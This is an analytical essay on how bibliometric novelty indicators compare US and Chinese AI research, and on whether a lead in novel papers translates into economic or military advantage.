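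These scores are not adjusted for home citation. For example, a Chinese paper might adapt a method from a foreign paper. Later, 60 Chinese papers cite only the Chinese paper and 10 cite both. Abroad, 5 papers cite both and 25 cite only the original. The score for that link is (60 − 15)/100 = 0.45, which looks highly disruptive. With foreign citers alone, it is (0 − 5)/30 = −0.17, because the paper replaced its source only in China.

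China's convergence with the West could thus partly reflect the growth of its domestic research community. Recalculating the scores using only citations from abroad would test this, as well as Larrègue and Gingras's suggestion that the disruption index sometimes records the replacement of internationally known references with local ones.

### Foreign citations are not neutral

Leaving out home citations means counting only those from foreign authors, who have preferences too. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022), Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found that Chinese chemistry articles received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries. Even after controlling for research quality, they estimated that Chinese articles received 28 percent fewer American citations. Only Chinese researchers with unusually deep networks in the United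 States could overcome part of this gap.

NISTEP's figures for all of science show a similar imbalance. The G7 countries published about 46 percent of non-Chinese papers from 2020 to 2022, but supplied 37 percent of the foreign citations to China's top-10-percent papers. Chinese authors published 32 percent of non-American papers and supplied 37 percent of the foreign citations to top American papers. Those papers received more citations from China than from the United States. Differences in subject may explain some of this, since medicine makes up more of Western research and engineering more of Chinese research.

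The discount in chemistry may not apply to AI. Physics World's *Citations in science are biased towards handful of nations* describes research that found China under-cited in the 1980s and 1990s. By the 2000s the pattern had reversed, particularly in physics, mathematics, engineering and computational sciences.

### Retraining the model without one country

Prescience depends on what later authors write about, whether or not they cite the focal paper. To see how each country's work looks from outside, Lockhart and colleagues therefore retrained their models three times, leaving out all papers with an author in the United States, then in China, then in the European Union. They used each new model to score the papers left out of its training.

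Suppose a Chinese paper combines two keywords with a probability of 0.000001 when it appears and 0.02 two years later. Its prescience is 13.8 − 3.9 = 9.9. If every later paper that used the combination was Chinese, a model that excluded Chinese papers would still give it a probability of 0.000001 after two years, and the paper's prescience would be 0.

Emergence (closeness to fast-growing research areas) and context prescience (based on the journals a paper cites) barely changed in any of the three versions. Content prescience (based on keywords) fell for all three places, which Lockhart and colleagues attribute to national cultures in how scientists describe their work.

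Researchers in the rest of the world were converging on the same areas as Chinese researchers, which is good evidence that China's lead on emergence doesn't come only from Chinese researchers crowding into areas that nobody else cares about. The test also makes it unlikely that the American lead on context prescience comes only from Americans following other Americans. But it can't show that anyone abroad followed a particular paper, because foreign researchers may have moved in the same direction for their own reasons.

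Lockhart and colleagues removed American papers but kept European ones, so their test also does not rule out a trend that stayed within the West. An American paper that only Europeans followed would still look prescient. Removing both American and European papers would show whether the Western lead remains when only papers from the rest of the world are used to judge it.

The fall in content prescience is harder to interpret. Some trends may have stayed within one country or spread abroad under different keywords. This matters for China because its only lead on prescience is its share of content-prescient papers. It is unclear whether China would still lead if each country's papers were judged only from outside that country, since American and European scores also fell and Lockhart and colleagues plot the changes without giving values. They describe no such test for disruption, or for AI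 separately.

### Blocs in AI research

If AI research is dividing into national blocs, a paper could transform the work in one bloc and go unnoticed in the other, and a worldwide score would blend the two results. Science Japan's *Science and Technology Indicators 2024* (2024) describes a split across science as a whole between a camp of G7 and other OECD countries and a camp of China and the Global South. About 70 percent of the citations to top papers from Iran, Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia came from the camp that includes China.

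The best evidence on AI is *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, by Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, which covers AI papers published up to 2021. For each year, they generated 500 random networks of citations between countries that matched, on average, each country's real number of partners and total citations given and received. They calculated how many standard deviations the real number of citations between two countries was above or below the random average, and did the same for joint papers.

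The United States and China have exchanged more citations than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number has kept rising. But it has risen more slowly than in the random networks, and the shortfall became more significant between 2000 and 2021. The same is true of joint papers. Relative to the size of their research communities, the two countries therefore came to cite and work with each other less, even though the totals grew.

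Britain and Germany became more closely tied to the United States and less to China, while India, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. These shifts also appeared when Gallo and colleagues used a different method of generating random networks. Their finding that some countries bridge the United States and China is less secure. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both in the main analysis, but no country did under the alternative method.

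Like the baseline of Deng and colleagues, these random networks do not account for subject matter. If American and Chinese authors specialised in different parts of AI, they would cite each other less than expected even if they were not avoiding each other's work. The networks also leave out home citations. If authors in both countries replaced half of all their foreign references with domestic ones, the links between countries would shrink along with the totals used to predict them. This would barely change the method's results, so the method could understate how far the two countries have separated.

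Gallo and colleagues also add together the citations in both directions, so their result can't show whether AI has the same imbalance as science as a whole, where Chinese authors cite leading American papers more readily than G7 authors cite leading Chinese ones.

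## Research that is unpublished, too recent or produced by AI

Novelty indicators can't measure a result that a company kept secret, because it has no keywords, references or citations to analyse. Leaving out home citations or retraining a model without one country's papers doesn't solve this, since both methods still rely on published research. A better database also can't supply the later papers needed to score recent work, or show which country should get the credit when an AI system did the research.

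### What companies keep to themselves

For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, leading AI companies began asking employees to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers to Not Work* (Bratton, June 2026) again described frontier AI companies as sharing less research.

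Companies also publish less about the models they release. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware and training method. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that industry produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their largest systems.

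A report that omits its method counts as much towards a novelty score as a complete paper, because it still has references, keywords and citations. Papers that companies hold back affect a country's score, but nobody outside those companies knows how many there are.

The papers that companies publish may not represent their research as a whole. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The companies' research concentrated increasingly on aligning and testing models before release. A count of papers can't show whether the companies are studying released products less or publishing less of what they learn about them.

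There appears to be no similar study of Chinese companies. Some of them have been more open about their models than their American rivals. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025 and later described the training method in *Nature*. But a company can release a model without publishing a paper about it, and can still keep its other research secret.

If American companies do withhold more, the United States loses part of its share of novel papers. The effect on its rate of novel papers depends on the measure. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Papers written entirely by company researchers had an average disruption index 42 percent higher than papers from universities. University papers cited more unusual combinations of sources,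 with a median atypicality 2.8 times as high in 2020. Both differences remained after controls for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

Suppose a country has 8,000 university papers and 2,000 company papers. On disruption, 5 percent of the university papers and 7 percent of the company papers reach the world's top group, so the country's rate is 5.4 percent. On atypicality, the figures are 5 and 2 percent, so the rate is 4.4 percent. If the companies stopped publishing and the thresholds stayed the same, both rates would become 5 percent. The country's research would appear less disruptive and more atypical, even though its researchers were doing the same work.

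Liang and colleagues also found that company researchers disproportionately cite other companies' papers. A company that kept publishing while its rivals stopped would therefore lose many of the citations it was most likely to receive.

Secrecy can also shift credit for prescience to a later team. If a company combines two subjects in private and a university team publishes the same combination a year later, the university gets the high score, and the company's own paper looks routine if it appears after the combination has become common. These effects are probably small in the results of Lockhart and colleagues, because their data end in 2023, soon after companies became more secretive, but they will matter more in any update.

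### Results withheld because they are valuable

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

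Anthropic had been more open in July, when the findings were less dangerous. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Two cases don't establish a rule, but here the company published the results that attackers couldn't use and withheld the ones they might be able to use, which a novelty indicator therefore can't score.

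Even if the companies publish the December findings later, a prescience score based on the publication date would be wrong, because it would compare the work with research from that year, when others might already have found the same weaknesses. Correcting the score would require the dates of discovery.

According to the statement, American laboratories are also not the only ones doing research. A Chinese laboratory that found the same weaknesses would have similar reasons to keep them secret. The known secrecy in this case is American, but the two companies chose to announce that they were withholding something, so it is weak evidence that the United States has more to hide.

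Classified research presents the same problem on a larger scale. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented an equivalent method in 1977 and published it. Britain kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. Until then, any comparison based on published papers would have credited the discovery entirely to the United States.

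Neither the United States nor China publishes a full account of its classified AI research, so its extent is unknown. Military funding is not a reliable measure of how much research is classified, because armed forces also pay for open research. For example, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported Lockhart and colleagues' study. China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the military, publishes in international journals.

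Each country's secret work lowers its measured share, but it lowers the country's rate only if that work is more novel than what the country publishes. This is plausible for a breakthrough in code-breaking, but less so for the routine engineering that makes an existing system work on a drone.

### The wait for a score

Recent papers are missing from the comparison because the data do not yet cover the full window needed to score them. The table shows the newest papers that each measure can score with a full window, depending on the last year of data. The final column gives the data needed to score a paper from 2025, such as DeepSeek's on R1.

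| Measure | Years of later papers needed | Newest papers, data to 2023 | Newest papers, data to 2025 | Data needed for a 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption index | 5 | 2018 | 2020 | 2030 |
| Prescience | 2 | 2021 | 2023 | 2027 |
| Emergence | 0 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |

Because the data end in 2023, the newest papers with a complete prescience score came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. Lockhart and colleagues' charts are captioned as showing countries' shares of prescient papers through 2023, but the methods section doesn't explain how the team scored papers from 2022 and 2023.

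A shorter window can't be the whole explanation. If the data end in 2023, a 2023 paper's first and second surprise scores would be identical, so every 2023 paper would have a prescience of 0 and there would be no top 5 percent. A 2022 paper's score would cover only one year and miss much of the change. If the probability of its combination rose from 0.000001 to 0.0005 in the first year and to 0.02 in the second, its prescience would be 6.2 after one year and 9.9 after two.

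Lockhart and colleagues may have had newer data for this purpose. According to the caption of a supplementary chart, their count of emerging areas runs up to 2025. If their data for that year were complete, they could have scored papers from 2023 properly. Otherwise, the prescience curves may stop before the end of the charts. Until the team explains which is the case, it is safest to read the curves only up to 2021.

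The same applies to disruption scores after 2018. A score based on one or two years of citations favours papers that people notice quickly, and researchers may cite one country's papers sooner than another's.

ChatGPT may still have affected the prescience scores of papers written before its release. A 2021 paper that combined language models with school teaching could score highly because thousands of researchers were writing about chatbots by 2023. This would favour whichever country had more researchers working on such subjects in 2021.

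Emergence can be calculated without later papers, so it is the only one of the three indicators that can describe current research. Comparing the newest scores on each indicator would therefore combine China's recent strength on emergence with an American lead in prescience from two or more years earlier.

### Which country gets an AI's papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, all written by an internal model. They covered 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

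Under the usual attribution rules, a manuscript that lists OpenAI employees in California as its authors counts for the United States. If it lists only an AI model, it has no author with a workplace, so an analyst would have to leave it out or credit the home country of the company that developed the model.

Crediting the company that built the AI would be a new rule, and it would conflict with how analysts treat other tools. They count a paper for the country where the researcher works, so if a mathematician in Beijing uses an American model to prove a theorem, the paper counts for China. Counting papers this way measures where people use AI for research, which may be a different country from the one that built the AI.

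Credit may also go to whoever explains the results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". If a mathematician in Paris turns one of the proofs into a clear journal article, later authors may cite that article instead of the manuscript, which would give France the citations for an American model's discovery.

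### How a flood of papers changes the scores

The 722 manuscripts are few compared with a year's output in mathematics, but they could matter in a narrow field, and other laboratories could release many more. In a field with 2,000 papers a year, the top 5 percent is 100 papers. Adding 722 papers expands the top group to 136 and can change the share of the original papers that qualify, even though those papers are the same. If none of the new papers qualifies, 136 of the original 2,000 do, and their share rises from 5 to 6.8 percent. If 100 of the new papers qualify, only 36 of the original papers do, and their share falls to 1.8 percent.

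A flood of AI manuscripts would also change the disruption index of papers that the AI never cited. The focal paper in the earlier example had an n_f of 10, an n_b of 5 and an n_r of 25, for a score of 0.125. If 100 AI manuscripts cite one of its references but not the paper itself, n_r rises to 125 and the score falls to 5/140, or 0.036. If 20 manuscripts instead cite both the paper and its references, n_b rises to 25 and the score falls to −15/60, or −0.25. An AI system that cites earlier work more thoroughly than people do would make much of the literature look less disruptive.

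Surprise and prescience scores would depend on when a company released its papers. If it released 50 manuscripts with the same new combination of keywords in one year, the combination would look ordinary. If it released one and held back the other 49 for two years, the first would look prescient, although the research would be the same.

An analyst could limit the distortion by scoring AI-produced papers separately, or by counting a batch from one model as a single contribution. Both require authors to disclose how much of the work AI did. Disclosure was easy for OpenAI's manuscripts, but it will be harder when a researcher has used a model for part of the work.

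### AI-assisted writing

Many more papers have human authors who used AI to write or edit the text. There appears to be no direct study of how this changes disruption or prescience scores, but there is evidence that the text of papers has changed.

*More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compares more than 26,000 papers from eight fields, including machine learning, with work from the preceding five years. For each field and year, it checks 300 papers against a fixed sample of 3,000 earlier ones, so that the growth of the literature does not inflate the result. Doron-Arad and Mossel used a language model to convert passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then counted passages that were close in meaning and shared several terms, excluding those with five consecutive words in common.

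In the average paper, the share of text that resembled recent work rose from 0.43 percent in 2015–2020 to 1.34 percent in 2025. That share is still small, but a quarter of the 2025 papers had at least one such passage. The number of matches that a language model judged to express essentially the same scientific idea also rose, from about 26 a year to 139.

Doron-Arad and Mossel consider AI writing a plausible contributor to the increase but don't claim to have shown that it is the cause. The timing suggests that it can't be the only cause, since their statistical test dates the start of the increase to 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They did not compare countries.

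The missing citations are a bigger concern for the disruption index than the similar wording. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of pairs of papers with matching passages rose from 290 to 1,310, but the number in which the later paper cited the earlier one rose from 27 to 36. If a paper takes an idea from a source without citing it, later papers that cite both may count towards n_f instead of n_b, which makes the borrowing paper look more disruptive. But many of the matches may be coincidences, so the size of this effect is unknown.

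*Scientific slop* warns that generative AI also makes false citations easier to produce. A database can't link an invented reference to a real paper. If the invented reference replaced a genuine one, the effect is the same as a gap in the database, and the citing paper's disruption score can rise.

AI also makes it easier to produce formulaic papers. *Forty years of changes in scientific publishing* estimates that there were 11,577 more papers based on nine public datasets than earlier trends would predict, and associates the increase with generative AI. A paper that tests for a link between one recorded habit and one recorded disease could score as surprising just because nobody had tested that pair before.

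These changes could affect China and the United States differently. *AI in transplantation* cites an analysis which found that text modified by language models has become more common since early 2023 and appears in up to 22 percent of computer science abstracts. The increase is most marked among authors from regions where English is not the dominant language, which would include China.

The emergence indicator is particularly sensitive to AI editing, because Lockhart and colleagues measure a keyword's growth by counting how often it occurs in abstracts. If Chinese authors used several English terms for the same technique and an AI editor replaced them all with the standard one, that term would appear to grow quickly. More Chinese papers might then count as close to an emerging area. Standard terms could also reduce the national differences in vocabulary that Lockhart and colleagues found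 when they retrained their model, which could change China's content prescience even if its research stayed the same. Comparing the scores of abstracts before and after AI editing would measure these effects.

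## From novel research to strategic advantage

Governments compare countries' novelty scores because they expect original research to bring wealth or military strength. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that new ideas spread around the world as public goods, even though national governments pay for much of the science and justify the cost by its industrial or military benefits at home.

Even so, they conclude that a country that leads in emerging areas but lags in prescient work can exploit known opportunities but is badly placed to create new ones. In the undated summary of the earlier work, Evans gave more specific advice, recommending that the United States spend more on high-risk, high-return science, for example through ARPA-E and ARPA-H, the federal agencies that fund ambitious energy and health research.

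Novelty scores only describe papers. To get from a lead in novelty to a strategic lead, one also has to accept three premises:

1. The country where an idea appears gains more from it than other countries do.
2. New ideas limit what a country's AI can do more than computing power, talent or engineering does.
3. More capable AI makes a country richer or militarily stronger.

### Who gains from a new idea

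The best argument for a home advantage is that much scientific knowledge is tacit, meaning that researchers pick it up by doing the work and never write it down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, and none of the scientists he interviewed had managed it from published papers alone. Training a large AI model probably takes similar know-how, such as recognising early that a run is going wrong. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* cites the economist Wolfgang Keller's view that no global pool of technology exists, because development stays local and tacit. If Keller is right, a prescient paper is mainly valuable as a sign that a country has people who could do the next piece of work.

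Novel research doesn't always give the country or company that produced it an advantage over its rivals. Eight Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the other leading Chinese laboratories all build their language models on it. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer, but that hasn't stopped anyone from using it. Even among American companies, OpenAI gained more from the transformer at first than Google did. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google spent the next year catching up.

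The United States as a whole still benefited before China did, but the American origin of the idea doesn't explain this well. Chinese companies could read the paper on the day it came out, and they had the same five years to build a chatbot. Money, chips and a willingness to bet on very large models explain it better.

Keeping a method secret doesn't seem to delay competitors much either. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and described the general approach without publishing the training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the first proprietary model with an equal score.

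A four-month lead could still matter a lot if it helps the leading country get further ahead. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, may be one reason why American companies pulled ahead again in late 2026. It is too early to tell, because a few months of data aren't enough to distinguish a lasting change from the timing of a few releases.

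AI companies behave as if their knowledge is worth protecting. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. But this is evidence for the value of unpublished knowledge, which novelty indicators can't measure.

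Lockhart and colleagues' account of spillovers also counts against a large home advantage. They write that no country's advances stay within its borders, and that pathbreaking work in one country spurs development everywhere. They base this partly on context prescience, which hardly changed when they retrained the model without a country's own papers. The American lead is also clearest in context prescience, so on their reading the United States leads most clearly in work that the rest of the world takes up.

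Ideas also seem to travel between the two countries faster than they used to. Ish and colleagues found that until 2010, the mix of topics in Chinese AI research was closer to the American mix of earlier years than to that of the same year. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* uses different data and dates the end of the lag to 2018. It gives open access to papers and algorithms as one reason for China's rapid progress.

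None of this shows that the home advantage is zero. Ish and colleagues ended their 2019 study by asking how much value a country gets from its own research beyond what that research gives the world, and there still appears to be no good estimate. One way to estimate it would be to take a set of prescient AI papers and compare how long companies in each paper's home country and companies abroad took to use the idea.

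### Knowledge flows in AI patents

Patents are closer to commercial use than papers, so they are a better place to look for strategic advantage. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared 876,668 AI patents granted in the United States between 1976 and 2023 with 651,630 granted in China between 2010 and 2023. They identified these patents using a language model they had trained on patents that the US patent office had labelled by hand.

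About 97 percent of the patents the new classifier flags are about AI, and it finds 91 percent of all AI patents, according to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. The patent office's own method scored about 40 percent on both measures. By the classifier's count, China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197.

Chinese AI patents cite American patents far more intensively than American AI patents cite Chinese ones. They also cite American patents more intensively than Chinese patents in other fields do. Citations between the two countries have become more common since 2005, so Fang and colleagues see no sign that the two systems are separating.

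These results fit two opposite interpretations. In one, American research benefits China because Chinese inventors learn from it without paying for it. In the other, China depends on the United States, which makes it vulnerable. Fang and colleagues lean towards the second when they suggest that China is more exposed to tighter restrictions. But restrictions can't stop Chinese engineers from reading published American patents. They can limit hiring, joint projects and equipment sales, but patent citations don't show how much Chinese inventors rely on any of those.

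The asymmetry may also overstate China's dependence on the United States. The American patents go back to 1976, so they offer an older stock to cite. Fang and colleagues count patents by the office that granted them, and many US patents belong to Japanese, Korean, European or Chinese companies. If they sorted the citations the same way, some of China's apparent dependence on America is really dependence on those companies.

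Fang and colleagues also measured how much a company's share price rose on the day it received a patent. In both countries the rise was larger for AI patents than for others, which is evidence against the view that China's AI patents are worthless products of government targets. The result doesn't show which country gains more from an idea, because it compares AI patents with non-AI patents within each country.

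### Ideas, compute and engineering

Anthropic has published some of the best recent evidence that ideas matter more than hardware. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed they took more.

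The word "most" allows exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that the figure would undermine treaties that rely on monitoring large computers. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. These models matter most for a comparison of frontiers.

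The final training run is also only part of the computing that goes into a model, because researchers use compute to find out which ideas work. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers, but spending this much suggests that Anthropic is short of chips rather than ideas.

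Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula to describe how researchers and compute depend on each other:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose two countries have equal research labour, human or AI, and one has four times as much research compute. The country with more compute would improve its software 4^0.45, or about 1.9, times as fast. To keep up, the other would need about 3.1 times as much labour. The exponents are one modeller's assumption, so the exact numbers mean little, but research does need both labour and compute, because progress requires having ideas and testing them.

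The formula probably understates the value of chips, because AI labour runs on them as well. It also has no term for originality. A researcher who refines known methods counts as much as one who invents new ones, so we can't use the formula to judge whether a lead in prescience would help.

Some ideas are worth having only if one can use them at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model at a time, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A laboratory limited to small runs would see a 10 percent gain and might drop the idea. Two countries with different amounts of computing power can therefore benefit very differently from the same paper.

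Chinese companies are the best evidence that ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. 祁 credits new algorithms, better architectures and more efficient training for their rapid progress with much less compute than their American rivals had. Bloomberg Intelligence drew the same contrast between American laboratories with plentiful Nvidia chips and leaner Chinese ones, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). This supports the premise that ideas matter, but it fits poorly with the novelty rankings, which supposedly show that China is weak in original work.

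A more basic problem with using Anthropic's account to support the rankings is that the algorithms Kaplan and McCandlish describe are mostly unpublished. Even if algorithms matter more than chips, a country's prescience score could be a poor guide to the ideas its best laboratories use.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

If the novelty of a country's published research limited its AI capability, countries that score well on prescience should have the best models. The United States does have the best models, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the test.

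During most of 2026 the US–China AI gap seemed to be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10 to 15 percent on average over the preceding year, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. Then the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, adding harder reasoning problems, real software engineering and more private questions. In early December, 祁 reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 percent less. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version of the index and ranked twelfth on the new one.

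Percentages are a bad way to express the gap because these scales have no natural zero. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index for comparing models over time. On that index, Raschka found the same two models 8 percent apart in the same week, with Fable 5.2 at 368 and Kimi at 337.

The time it takes to catch up is easier to interpret. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days had passed since an American model first reached Kimi's score on the Progress Index. No better open model came out in the following weeks, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured just after a Chinese release will therefore look much shorter than one measured just before the next.

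Other estimates of the lag are longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models' hacking abilities and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months and links it to export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

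All these figures leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one is well ahead of Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. China's best public models were probably three to nine months behind at the end of 2026, depending on the task.

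The American lead in AI models is consistent with the American lead in prescience, but chips, money or secret research could also explain it. Europe is a more informative case because it scores better than China on prescience but builds worse models. Lockhart and colleagues credit Europe, like the United States, with a persistent lead in prescient work across science. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for nearly all of the ten best models in the index that 祁 cites, and on Raschka's chart the Chinese model Kimi is ahead of every open-weight model from Europe.

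The comparison is imperfect because Google does a lot of its AI research in London and the European result covers all of science. But it still shows that a country or region can excel at prescient research without having the best AI, as one would expect if compute and investment limited AI progress more than a shortage of novel research did.

### From capability to economic power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the technologies that matter most to national power are general-purpose ones, such as electricity and computing, and that the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. Ding disagrees with the usual argument for racing to the frontier, which is that the country with the best AI will dominate the industries that sell it, collect the profits and set the standards.

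Ding's evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, the most science-based industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American manufacturing, which was possible because the country trained a broad base of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. But American firms adopted computers across more of the economy, and Japan never caught up.

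If Ding is right, even a clear lead in original AI research could matter less than whether hospitals, factories and local governments have people who can use AI. Ding has also argued that China looks much stronger on measures of innovation than on measures of how widely its firms adopt new technology, so analysts who look only at research may overestimate China's power.

The theory rests on a few cases, and AI may be different. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings around them, whereas a company can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. This shortens part of the delay, but companies still have to retrain staff and reorganise work, which were also the slow parts of adopting computers.

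A stronger objection is that some advantages don't require diffusion. A small group with the best hacking model could find and exploit flaws in a rival's software before anyone fixed them. A six-month lead might then be decisive, regardless of how many factories used AI. Cyberattack is probably the best reason to care about the frontier itself, although even here the advantage would come from having the best model, whoever wrote the most prescient papers.

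Diffusion also crosses borders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index, at 60 percent of the price. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of Chinese ones that can each change the price of AI. An American manufacturer can download a Chinese model and use it to become more productive, in which case the United States gets much of the economic benefit of Chinese technology.

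Some evidence suggests that AI expertise is spreading within China. SCCEI reports that the share of Chinese AI patents from outside the early centres nearly doubled, while American AI patents stayed concentrated in places like the San Francisco Bay Area. Chinese private firms were also somewhat more likely to cite patents from universities and state-owned enterprises than from other private firms, so public research seems to reach industry. However, these figures describe who invents AI, so they don't test Ding's argument about who uses it.

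On Ding's theory, the novelty rankings might even favour China, which leads on emergence. A country that puts many researchers into fast-growing areas may also be training the engineers who will later spread those techniques. This is an open question, though, since researchers who publish on a popular subject may never work in industry.

### What military adoption requires

History also suggests that inventing a military technology does not guarantee benefiting from it. Britain introduced the tank in 1916. In 1940 Germany defeated France, although the French army had about as many tanks and some of them had better armour. The German tanks had radios, and their crews had trained to fight alongside infantry and aircraft. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that armed forces differ in their ability to adopt an innovation, depending on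 its cost and how much they must reorganise to use it.

Consider software that recognises vehicles from a drone. A published paper might describe the recognition method. To use it in war, an army also needs:

- images from its own cameras, in bad weather and with the enemy trying to hide
- chips that are small enough to fit on the drone and work without a network connection
- tests that show how often the software mistakes a bus for a tank
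- contracts and factories that can replace drones as fast as the enemy destroys them
- officers who know when to overrule the software

*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* cites a 2018 report by Horowitz and colleagues that lists data, skilled engineers and computing power as sources of national strength in AI. The report also describes China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military as a possible advantage. A country could be strong in all of these areas and have average novelty scores. Bibliographic records contain almost no information about these factors, and some of that information is secret in both countries.

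The military benefits may also take a long time to appear. Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* that electricity changed warfare over several decades, mostly by changing the industries that supported armies. If AI follows the same path, civilian adoption will matter more to military power than early weapons will. If instead a few systems for hacking or targeting prove decisive, procurement and secrecy will matter more. In either case, a count of prescient papers would not be a good predictor of military power.

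### Does research culture explain the prescience gap?

Lockhart and colleagues attribute the Western advantage in prescience to institutions that reward crossing between disciplines, tolerate failure and give prestige to surprising results. They therefore advise countries that want prescient research to support curiosity-driven work, interdisciplinary hiring and risky projects with uncertain timelines. To lead in emerging areas, they recommend scanning for trends centrally, moving money quickly and building large coordinated teams.

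This may be good advice, but Lockhart and colleagues don't test it. Their study doesn't measure how institutions treat failure or hire across disciplines. They infer a difference in culture because the gap persists in rates as well as shares, so the number of papers can't explain it. But differences in fields, wealth, foreign-trained staff or how journals treat unknown universities could also produce a gap in rates. In their discussion, they also drop prestige, the other explanation they had suggested.

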